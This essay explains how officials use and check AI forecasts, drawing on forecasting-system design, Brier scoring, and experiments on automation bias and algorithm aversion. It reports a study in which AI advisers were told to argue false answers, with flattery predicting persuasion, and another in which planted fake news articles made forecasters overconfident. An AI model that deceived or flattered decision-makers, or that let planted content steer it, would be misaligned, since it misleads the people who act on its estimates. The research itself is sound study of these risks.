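# How decision-makers use and check AI forecasts and capability assessments

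## What AI forecasts and capability assessments are, and who acts on them

An AI forecast is an AI system's estimate of how likely a future or hidden event is, usually given as a probability. Governments, armed forces and intelligence services now receive these forecasts alongside those of their own analysts. A minister's morning briefing might contain the line "80% likely that the neighbor mobilizes by March." The estimator is the person or machine that produced the line, and the decision-maker is the person who decides whether to act on it and answers for the result.

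The line combines several claims. One is about intention, that the neighbor's leaders want to call up their army or soon will. Another is about timing, because a mobilization in May would count against the forecast even if the plan had been real all along. Both depend on a claim about capability, that the neighbor has the reservists, trains and fuel to mobilize. A capability assessment is an estimate of what an actor or system can do, as distinct from what it intends to do. Intelligence services have long made this distinction. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* describes the agency's analysts as studying the plans, intentions and capabilities of foreign nations.

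Separating the claims changes what a decision-maker would ask next. Suppose the neighbor is 95% likely to be able to mobilize, 90% likely to decide to mobilize if it is able, and 94% likely to do it by March if it decides to. Multiplying these gives about 80%. But an estimator could also reach 80% by treating the ability and the timetable as certain and doubting only whether the leader will decide to mobilize. More satellite photographs of rail yards might help a little in the first case, but they would be nearly useless in the second, since no photograph shows a decision that nobody has made yet.

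### How a language model arrives at a number

Computers have made statistical forecasts for decades by fitting mathematical models to tables of data. Newer systems estimate probabilities from news articles, reports and other loose text, a task that *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) calls judgmental forecasting. These systems are built around a large language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), developers usually surround the model with a "scaffold", a program that takes it through a long research process with set prompts and tools.

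The process often starts by splitting the question into parts. In the mobilization example, useful parts would be how often the neighbor has called up reservists in earlier crises, whether exercises are already under way, and what its parliament must approve. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) proposes a scaffold that derives a starting probability from data, then adjusts it for factors specific to the case. Some start-ups give different parts of a question to models from different companies and have them debate the answer, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

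The next step is to search for news. In the AIA Forecaster, which a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater built, several copies of the model (called agents) search separately. Each agent chooses its next query based on what the last one returned, then gives a probability at the end. The system uses several agents because Alur and colleagues found single runs unstable. An agent may miss the key article, fix on the wrong historical frequency, or reach an odd probability by chance. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt the system from its published description with ten agents and up to six searches each.

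Forecasting systems then combine several forecasts into one. The system at Elon Musk's company xAI takes the plain average of eight. Bridgewater's group tried asking a model to read all the forecasts and write a final figure, but the results were substantially worse than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The group's working version has a supervisor agent that looks for points on which the other agents disagree and runs further searches to settle them. In the rebuilt version, the supervisor overrides the average only when its confidence is high.

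The last step is an arithmetic correction that moves forecasts away from 50%. Developers apply it because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, so an event with a true chance of 85% may come out at 60%. A simple method is to convert the probability to odds and raise the odds to a power. With a power of two, 70% (odds of 7 to 3) becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%; 30% falls to about 16%; and 50% stays the same. Under that rule, the minister's 80% would have started as 67%, and quite possibly no agent in the system produced the figure of 80%.

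### What makes such a number good

In an invented example, one border crisis in four over past decades ended in mobilization. That is the base rate, or how often events of the same kind have happened before. Four new crises arise, and only crisis A ends in mobilization. The table compares an estimator who studied each case, one who gives the base rate every time, and one who always gives a probability of 0 or 1. The squared gap is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), multiplied by itself.

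| Crisis | Outcome | Case-by-case forecast | Squared gap | Base rate forecast | Squared gap | Certain forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 25% | 0.5625 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 60% | 0.36 | 25% | 0.0625 | 100% | 1 |
| C | 0 | 30% | 0.09 | 25% | 0.0625 | 0% | 0 |
| D | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.0625 | 0% | 0 |
| Average | | | **0.125** | | **0.1875** | | **0.25** |

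The averages in the bottom row are Brier scores, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% to everything. The estimator who gave only 0% or 100% called three crises out of four correctly but also averaged 0.25, because the miss on B scored 1.

The score combines two qualities, calibration and discrimination, that a decision-maker needs to keep apart. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events called 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. The estimator who repeated the base rate is perfectly calibrated here, having said 25% four times and seen one event in four. But those forecasts don't help a general decide which border to reinforce, since A and D got the same number. They lack discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to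 events that do not. The case-by-case estimator showed discrimination by giving A 80% and the others an average of 33%. Four questions are too few to tell whether that estimator is well calibrated; we would need dozens of forecasts near 80% to see whether about four in five came true. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) splits the Brier scores of several language models in this way and finds that the better models generally lead on both qualities.

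Real systems' scores are closer together than those of the invented ones. On ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, Alur and colleagues found that their forecaster scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with the best search method, an improvement they consider large.

A real forecast similar to the minister's shows how little one success proves. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with 80% certainty, four months ahead, for a US government client. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.04, but a system that gave an 80% chance of invasion at every tense border in the world would have scored the same on Ukraine. To tell the two systems apart, the client would need their forecasts for borders where no invasion happened.

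None of these calculations depends on how confident a forecast sounds. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock faced a similar problem with human experts in the 1980s, when analysts with excellent credentials disagreed fundamentally about where the cold war was going. Tetlock collected forecasts that events could prove right or wrong, and waited for the results. Language models, like experts, are good at giving plausible-sounding reasons, Harford observes, so those reasons are no substitute for a track record.

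A confident forecast is not a sign of good evidence either. Zhang and Stadie planted two invented news articles that pointed in opposite directions, expecting the forecasts to become less certain. Instead, the systems made more confident forecasts than they had without the articles, favoring the side of whichever article influenced the model more. Their written rationales mentioned the conflict, but it did not lower the confidence of their forecasts. The hedging habit causes the opposite error, an overly cautious forecast despite strong evidence, so readers cannot judge the strength of the evidence from a forecast's tone alone.

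An official format doesn't make a report reliable either. According to CNN, as relayed by Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered details of a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot in spring 2026, and it wrongly identified the material as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation. If the account is accurate, the format did more to persuade officers than the evidence did. However, the account rests on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes, and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions.

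### Who receives them now

The clearest official statement comes from the CIA, whose deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in a speech on April 9, 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement, while Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* says more cautiously that the agency used AI to generate it. The difference matters because having a person read a draft before it goes out is already a kind of check.

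Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" for analysts, which will be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They will draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's standards and flag trends. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis promised. That is hard to reconcile with having AI draft key judgments, which are the conclusions at the top of an assessment and often the only part a busy leader reads. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, though The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports the assurance that humans will keep making the important decisions. DiMolfetta's (2026) *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has ruled out waiting for a risk-free version of the technology.

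Less information is public outside the United States. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting start-up Mantic has worked for the British government. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies use AI widely and almost entirely in secret, so announcements like Ellis's probably reveal only a small part of that use.

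*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how decision-makers receive findings from AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned the Alan Turing Institute to find out how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence", meaning insights that come wholly or partly from machine learning. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers interviewed officials and ran a tabletop exercise with senior ones. Decision-makers were more confident in AI's ability to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and they trusted its findings more when sources that did not depend on AI agreed. The study recommended short expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. It examined an earlier generation of AI systems, but the officials' wish for corroboration does not depend on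 which model is used.

### Better warning, and the surprises that remain

A year later, the institute and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US technology-policy group, examined whether AI could give governments earlier warning of wars, coups and similar shocks. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) saw the most promise in tracking the conditions that make conflict more likely and in working out possible consequences immediately after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services seldom watch.

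The study sorts the available models by how far ahead they look. Scores of a country's political instability look years ahead, forecasts of the uncertain outcome of an expected event, such as an election, look months ahead, and predictions of where events will take place look days to weeks ahead. The study acknowledges that policymakers learn nothing new from a long-range model that rates Denmark stable and Niger unstable. Such a model could be useless to them even if it distinguished stable from unstable countries very well.

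Two obstacles held the field back. Wars and coups are rare and their records are patchy, so models have little to learn from. Many turning points also depend on the decision of one person, who may be impulsive, deceptive, or too obscure for anyone to have been watching. In terms of the minister's line, these obstacles affect forecasts of intention and timing more than forecasts of capability. The study therefore advised analysts to treat a model's output as one data point to compare with others, not as finished intelligence, but the CIA's machine-generated report goes beyond that advice.

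In April 2025, the study found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. AI forecasters have since matched the best human forecasters on broad sets of questions, though Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that nobody yet knows how far this skill carries over to less conventional questions. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), a retired officer and two strategists at the CIA, present a hopeful vision of AI in intelligence work, which they acknowledge depends heavily on substantial further advances.

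Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, thinks it is dangerous to hope for an AI oracle (*Myth of the AI Oracle*, 2026). Intelligence on closed states such as North Korea remains hard to collect, AI is adding to the supply of false information, and the data that exists describes the past. In 1962 the United States sent no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Lacking photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, on the grounds that it had never done such a thing before. A system trained only on history would lean toward the same error. Better estimates also would not have changed minds that were already made up. In 1973 Israel's military intelligence chief was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to.

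Brenner's deeper objection is that the future is not settled. Weather forecasts become less accurate further into the future, even though the weather does not react to them. But a government that sees its neighbor preparing for war will change its own plans, and so change the outcome being forecast. Brenner argues that more powerful AI would not escape this problem, because it would have a point of view, which it would defend persuasively, and anything with a point of view can be surprised.

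Parts of this argument apply equally to human estimators. Human analysts misread Cuba, and an AI forecaster that searches current news is not limited to its training data, though it can still give too little weight to something without precedent. In the Suez case the recipient would not listen, which is a reason to examine the recipient as well as the machine. Brenner goes too far in claiming that the future is "not amenable to probabilistic quantification", since Tetlock's method assigns probabilities to political events and scores the forecasts, and some forecasters do reliably better than others. The narrower claim that surprises will continue still holds, and optimists can accept it, because even with perfect calibration, one in five events given an 80% chance will not happen. Brenner, in turn, accepts that hours or days of extra warning are valuable.

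Decision-makers will get estimates that are often good and sometimes badly wrong, and the two look much the same on the page. This is partly an old problem, because leaders have always delegated their "senses and sense-making" to intelligence services, as Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, puts it in *AI and Expertise*. Leaders have learned to check what comes back by looking up the subordinate's record, asking what the subordinate stands to gain, pressing for reasons and sources, and getting someone else's opinion. Which of those checks still work when the subordinate is a machine?

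## How people respond to machine advice, and what improves the response

A decision-maker can misuse a machine's forecast in two opposite ways. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when available evidence shows it is wrong, as when a general moves reserves to the border on an 80% forecast that new photographs contradict. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than the alternative, as when the general ignores the forecast and listens to a staff officer with a worse record.

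Most warnings about military AI concern automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the warning, usually without evidence, until it sounds like established fact. Experiments have since found that people sometimes rely on machine advice too much and sometimes too little. Which error they make seems to depend on how well they know the task, how much is at stake, and above all whether they ever learn that the advice was wrong.

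### Tests on civilians and soldiers

In the largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, a task that fairly junior military personnel might do. After five practice pictures with feedback, each person had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds a "team member" then offered an identification, and the person could keep their first answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its answer was right.

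People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, switching rose and then fell with familiarity. The people least familiar with AI switched about 19% of the time, those in the middle 29%, and the most familiar 22%. When people were grouped by their scores on a short quiz about AI, the rise was smaller, from 22% to 25%, before switching fell to 16% among the highest scorers. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge of AI are impressed by it but don't know enough to see its limits.

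The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. It counts every switch, including switches to the right answer, and familiarity with AI predicts very little of who switches. The respondents were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct out of five practice pictures when guessing would give 2.5. For someone who can't tell the aircraft apart, listening to an extensively tested adviser is sensible rather than biased.

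Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds, compared with 11.6% for the civilians. (The paper's summary statistics give 14% and 23%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the cadets switched less in both cases.) The cadets responded to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, switching in 8.5% of rounds when it was extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. The civilians hardly reacted to either fact.

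Kahn and colleagues found that in the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. When only those of these rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimated rates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

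Both groups also failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, which Kahn and colleagues classify as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. The civilian total of 1,592 rounds is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560). If the total includes all of these rounds, many of the "rejections" were rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct first answer, so the participant had no reason to switch.

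It is also uncertain whether West Point's teaching made the cadets more discerning, because nobody assigned people to it at random. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice pictures right compared with the civilians' 52%. They also took the test in 2025, while the civilians took it in 2022, before most of them could have used a chatbot.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found a different pattern among military personnel. The team built a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tested it on 2,015 Israeli personnel in two experiments and found strong algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human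 intelligence officers than from the machine, especially when the strike would do heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study.

Here "aversion" means that the personnel held the machine to a stricter standard than a human source. They did not necessarily reject good advice, since approving fewer strikes may be the better decision. Simulations of lethal-force decisions from the Australian Army Research Centre also suggest that people sometimes ignore an AI tool's data entirely. Higher stakes are one plausible reason for the contrast with the aircraft studies. A wrong click on a picture of an aircraft harms no one, and people may expect more from a machine before they use its advice to kill.

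### How far people move toward the machine's number

A decision-maker who receives a probability can move part of the way toward it, whereas switching is all or nothing. Weight on advice measures this movement as a fraction of the distance from the decision-maker's first estimate to the adviser's. If a general puts the chance of mobilization at 40%, the machine gives 80%, and the general settles on 50%, the general has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, a weight of 0.25. Settling on 60% would be a weight of 0.5, and adopting the machine's figure would be a weight of 1.

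The right weight to give a machine's advice depends on whether the machine or the person is usually closer to the truth. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses a standard model in which both estimates scatter around the true value, independently of each other. If *r* is the variance of the person's errors divided by the variance of the machine's, the best weight on the advice is *r*/(1 + *r*). When both are equally accurate, *r* is 1 and the weight is 0.5. When the machine's typical error is half as large as the person's, *r* is 4 (two squared) and the weight is 0.8.

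Giving machine advice somewhat too much or too little weight harms accuracy less than one might expect, because the expected Brier score rises by the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance. Suppose a general puts the chance of mobilization at 40% and a machine puts it at 80%. If the machine is right, staying at 40% adds 0.16 to the expected score, while moving halfway, to 60%, adds only 0.04 and so removes three quarters of the avoidable error. If the general is right, moving halfway adds 0.04, while adopting the machine's 80% adds 0.16. Someone who has no idea which estimate is better therefore has good reason to split the difference.

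In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, 69 participants, who took part as a university assignment, played a city manager forecasting quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They made a first forecast, saw advice labeled as coming from an official AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then forecast again. The average weight they gave the advice was 0.38 for the official AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human. Under a second method, which counts rounds more heavily when the advice was far from the first forecast, the weights were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The two methods rank the sources differently and the margins of error overlap widely, so the experiment gives no good reason to think the label mattered. The advice did help, reducing the average error in that part of the game from 69.4 to 45.6.

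When participants saw both AI systems' advice at once, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the official AI and 0.28 to the personal one. An adviser who expects averaging like this has a motive to exaggerate. If a staff officer believes the answer is 50 and knows that the minister's chatbot will say 70, the officer can report 30 and let the minister average the two. Liu and Sinchaisri tested this tactic, using the true answers to set the exaggeration. The average error was 24.9, against 30.3 with honest advice, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a real office, the tactic would also mislead any minister who did not ask the chatbot, because the minister would have only the officer's exaggerated figure of 30.

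People often don't ask for a second opinion, and a few seconds of effort can evidently be enough to put them off. In another part of the game, participants had to type a short code within ten seconds, or eight in the last two rounds, to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code. With a ten-character code, they obtained it in 30% of rounds when they had ten seconds and 20% when they had eight. Twenty of the 69 participants didn't obtain it in any of these rounds. The codes got longer as the game went on, so fatigue may explain some of the decline.

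People respond differently again when the machine gives a verdict without a number. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed each of 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person was over 21. An AI assistant then labelled the face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. Payment rewarded honest probabilities. On average, people moved 7 percentage points toward the AI's verdict, but how far they moved depended heavily on their first estimate.

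Suppose a machine gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, its "over 21" verdict should multiply the odds of that answer by four. Someone who began at 50% should go to 80%, someone at 70% to about 90%, and someone at 10% to about 31%. The participants instead moved most when the AI contradicted a strong opinion and less when they were unsure. When they already put the chance of "over 21" above about 62%, hearing the AI say so did not change their estimate on average. Participants who were told how accurate the AI was behaved the same way.

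A simple rule fits the average behavior better than an adjusted version of Bayes' rule. People seem to treat the verdict as a condition their estimate has to meet. If they already think "over 21" is more likely than not, they leave their estimate unchanged. If not, they move it part of the way toward meeting the condition. A minister who follows this rule and already thinks war is likely will not become more confident when a machine agrees, even though agreement from a reliable and independent source is good evidence. Giving the minister a probability instead of a verdict might help, since a minister at 65% can see that 90% is a different estimate, but Kovach and colleagues did not test that.

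### Without feedback, a bad adviser keeps its influence

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn which machines give advice worth following. Participants first answered 30 hard questions with two possible answers each, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The participants in the first three experiments were students, who got about half the questions right.

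Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. To give the adviser a track record, the researchers had it defend the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, which showed how much influence it still had. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

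| Subject of the fifth conversation | Adviser's record in the first four | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question the participant was unsure about | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Half right | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| A question the participant had right and was very sure about | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

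The last two rows come from the third and most demanding experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to the different conditions. The students were on average 95% confident in the answer at stake, and the adviser argued for the wrong one. With feedback, they clearly distinguished between the advisers. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of students and the reliable one persuaded 38%, a gap that may be due to chance.

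The 67% is as important as the 48%. Feedback taught these students that their adviser was reliable, and two thirds of them then gave up a correct answer on its advice, even though they had been almost certain of it. A good record gives decision-makers a reason to trust the next forecast, but it also makes the adviser's occasional error more dangerous.

People's trust in the AI was high from the start, and they lowered it mainly after seeing mistakes. The fourth experiment recruited adults online, compared an AI adviser with human ones, and gave everyone feedback. In the first disagreement, before the advisers had a record, the AI persuaded 83% of people and the humans persuaded 50%. Later, an AI with a perfect record persuaded 90%, and one with a mixed record persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the record made little difference (51% against 45%). Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% recognized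 it as an AI rather than a person.

A vague suspicion did not protect people from bad advice. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants judged that the always-wrong adviser was wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed its advice just as often.

Strategic forecasting resembles the condition without feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that outside their laboratory, outcomes may become known late, have several causes, or never become clear at all. A minister who receives one forecast a week about events a year away will read 52 of them before learning how the first turned out. If the minister acts on a warning of war and no war comes, it may be unclear whether the warning was wrong or the action prevented the war.

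Even when outcomes arrive promptly, people learn slowly which adviser is better if the advisers differ less than those in the experiment. If one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 60%, the better one has a 74% chance of getting at least four of five questions right, but the worse one has a 34% chance. A minister who had seen five outcomes could easily prefer the wrong adviser. Four outcomes could make a difference in Jones and colleagues' experiments because the advisers' records were much further apart (always right, half right or always wrong).

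When people have no outcomes to judge advice by, they judge it by how it sounds. Jones and colleagues found that flattery predicted persuasion better than any other tactic they coded, though they did not vary it at random, so the result may partly reflect which participants were already being persuaded. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual speakers the opening words of an AI's answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on openings that expressed strong certainty about 65% of the time. In a separate test, about 15% of the answers that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, worded with strong certainty were wrong.

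Multiplying the two rates puts the risk of relying on a confident error at about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the rates come from different sets of questions, and newer models may word their answers differently. The difference between languages is still a useful warning for anyone who reads translated assessments. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but readers of Japanese took less notice of the hedges, so the extra hedging did not protect them.

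### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

If people can't always tell good machine advice from bad, adding a person may make a machine's forecasts worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination tended to outperform both people and AI when people were the better of the two, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

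An early experiment on forecasting had more encouraging results. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues had 991 people forecast real events with the help of a language model. One version of the assistant had instructions to follow the methods of top human forecasters, and another had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Surprisingly, even the deliberately bad forecaster helped, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having something to discuss the question with. The experiment did not compare people using the assistant with the AI alone, so it could not show whether the people added anything.

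That comparison matters more now that AI systems match the best human forecasters on broad sets of questions. Liu and Sinchaisri's city manager game is a small, recent example. In the rounds where two AI systems both gave honest advice, participants' final forecasts were off by 30.3 on average. That was much better than most people do in that game without advice, but if participants had ignored their own first forecasts and averaged the two recommendations, the error would have been 25.0. The result comes from 69 rounds, and the researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves, so it illustrates the pattern in the 2024 review but is weak evidence that the pattern holds for real systems.

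Despite this pattern, a minister may have good reason to adjust the machine's number. Participants in these experiments rarely had relevant information that the machine lacked, but a minister may have spoken to the neighboring country's president that morning. When a person has information like that, the weighted average from the previous example can improve on the machine's forecast. The danger is in changing a forecast merely because it feels too high.

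### How far the results apply to people in high office

Almost all the evidence above comes from students, cadets and paid volunteers. They worked alone for a few minutes on questions with known answers, and their mistakes had few consequences for them. A head of government has advisers, rivals and time, and usually reads the machine's estimate in a briefing that several people have edited. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the general public by noting that identifying aircraft is a job for junior personnel, but that is also a reason not to apply their numbers to a cabinet. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the test on officers in the middle and later stages of their careers, who may be more or less prone to either error.

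Jones and colleagues ordered the model to defend false answers, so their figures show how far people can be led but not how often ordinary AI systems mislead them. In the third experiment, replacing the conversation with a bare one-line recommendation reduced the share of people persuaded from 42% to 17%. A minister who reads one line in a briefing may therefore be harder to sway than an analyst who has spent an hour arguing with the system, but the system could still influence the minister if that analyst wrote the briefing.

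The most serious gap in this research concerns missed warnings. Kahn and colleagues note that their design captures only errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. For strategic warning, omission may well be the worse error. A government that relies on a system to flag preparations for war may stop looking for them itself, and none of these experiments measures how quickly that happens.

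### Remedies, and the evidence for each

Outcome feedback has the strongest support. Jones and colleagues assigned it at random and found that people noticed a bad adviser only when they received it, a result they then replicated. An office could provide this feedback by having the AI system forecast many short-term questions alongside the long-term ones and showing the decision-maker how the short-term forecasts turned out. This would help only as far as skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

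Feedback on outcomes can teach people that a machine deserves trust, but it does less to improve their own probability estimates. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies in which learning the outcomes did not improve calibration. Someone who says 95% when 70% would be accurate may keep doing so after seeing the outcomes.

Many forecasters recommend recording one's own estimate before seeing the machine's, and doing so takes little effort, but these experiments offer little direct evidence that it helps. Horowitz and Kahn, Liu and Sinchaisri, Kovach and colleagues, and Jones and colleagues all collected a first answer from everyone, so their experiments can't show what would have happened without one. Jones and colleagues' pooled data offer some indirect support. Participants who started out 50% sure of a correct answer gave it up about 82% of the time, compared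 with about 60% for those who started out 90% sure. Confidence in a correct first answer therefore offers some protection against giving it up. Recording the estimate also makes weight on advice measurable, so an office can later check whether its minister moved toward the machine when the machine was right.

The case for training rests mainly on the West Point comparison, and would be much stronger with random assignment. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI relied on it most, which is a reason for caution about short courses. It seems worth teaching people to ask, as the cadets did, how thoroughly tested an adviser is, and to give less weight to whether it is a machine.

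Explanations can help people evaluate machine advice, but they can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In the Israeli study, more detailed information removed the preference for human sources, and according to the abstract, explanations led people to evaluate the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. People then trusted the machine as much as they trusted a human officer, which is an improvement only if the machine deserves that trust. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, an adviser that could argue its case was far more persuasive than a bare recommendation, even when the adviser was wrong.

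The same experiment gives a reason to keep explanations. In the early conversations without feedback, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it defended a true answer and 48% when it defended a false one. When it gave only a recommendation, it won 25% and 32% respectively, so people who saw no arguments showed no sign of telling true answers from false ones. Arguments gave people something to examine, but could also persuade them of false answers. The comparison was exploratory, and it assumes that the explanation reflects how the system reached its answer.

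The newest remedy changes the probabilities that people see. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practiced on 100 pictures with the correct answers, then on others with an AI's prediction shown after each judgment, and finally took a test without the AI. The AI was right about 94% of the time in every version. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy and were often close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

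Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. At the start, participants across all groups classified only about 70% of the cells correctly, yet nearly half of their answers were 10% or lower or 90% or higher. In the cautious-display group, the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20. Classification accuracy improved by a few points in every group, so the cautious display seems to have taught people to be less certain, with little sign that it made them better at recognizing the cells.

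Many forecasting systems apply a final correction that moves probabilities away from 50%. The correction makes the forecasts more accurate, but this result suggests it may also make them less useful for training people who are already overconfident. The study tested people's judgment once they no longer had the AI, so it did not measure how novices would have used the probabilities in a live decision. A minister deciding whether to mobilize needs the system's best estimate. The more cautious figures belong in the exercises that analysts and officials do beforehand, clearly labeled so that nobody mistakes them for the system's real confidence.

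## Writing the question so that the answer can be checked

Feedback on outcomes can teach a decision-maker which forecasts to trust, but only if someone can tell whether a forecast came true. The question "Is the adversary preparing to attack?" is too vague to check. It has no deadline, armies prepare for attacks they never launch, and two officials could disagree a year later about the right answer. A checkable question needs a date, an event that outsiders can observe, and a rule for settling disputes about whether it happened.

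The table rewrites three vague questions that a minister might ask about a neighboring country.

| Subject | Vague question | Checkable question | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Does the neighbor mean to attack? | Will its government call up at least 50,000 reservists between January 1 and March 31? | A published decree or, failing that, a written finding by the defense ministry's analysts by April 30 |
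| Timeline | When will it attack? | Will at least 1,000 of its soldiers cross the border by March 31? By June 30? By December 31? | The reports of a border monitoring mission named in advance |
| Capability | Could it move an invasion force quickly? | In its autumn exercise, will two armored brigades reach the border district within ten days of the order? | Satellite images; no score if there is no exercise |

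The thresholds settle borderline cases in advance. Without the figure of 1,000 soldiers, those who forecast war and those who forecast peace could both claim to be right after a raid by forty commandos. Where the settlement criteria conflict with the headline question, the criteria have to take priority. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give their forecasting model this instruction in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. A minister needs the same reminder, because a busy reader will forget how the question defines "attack".

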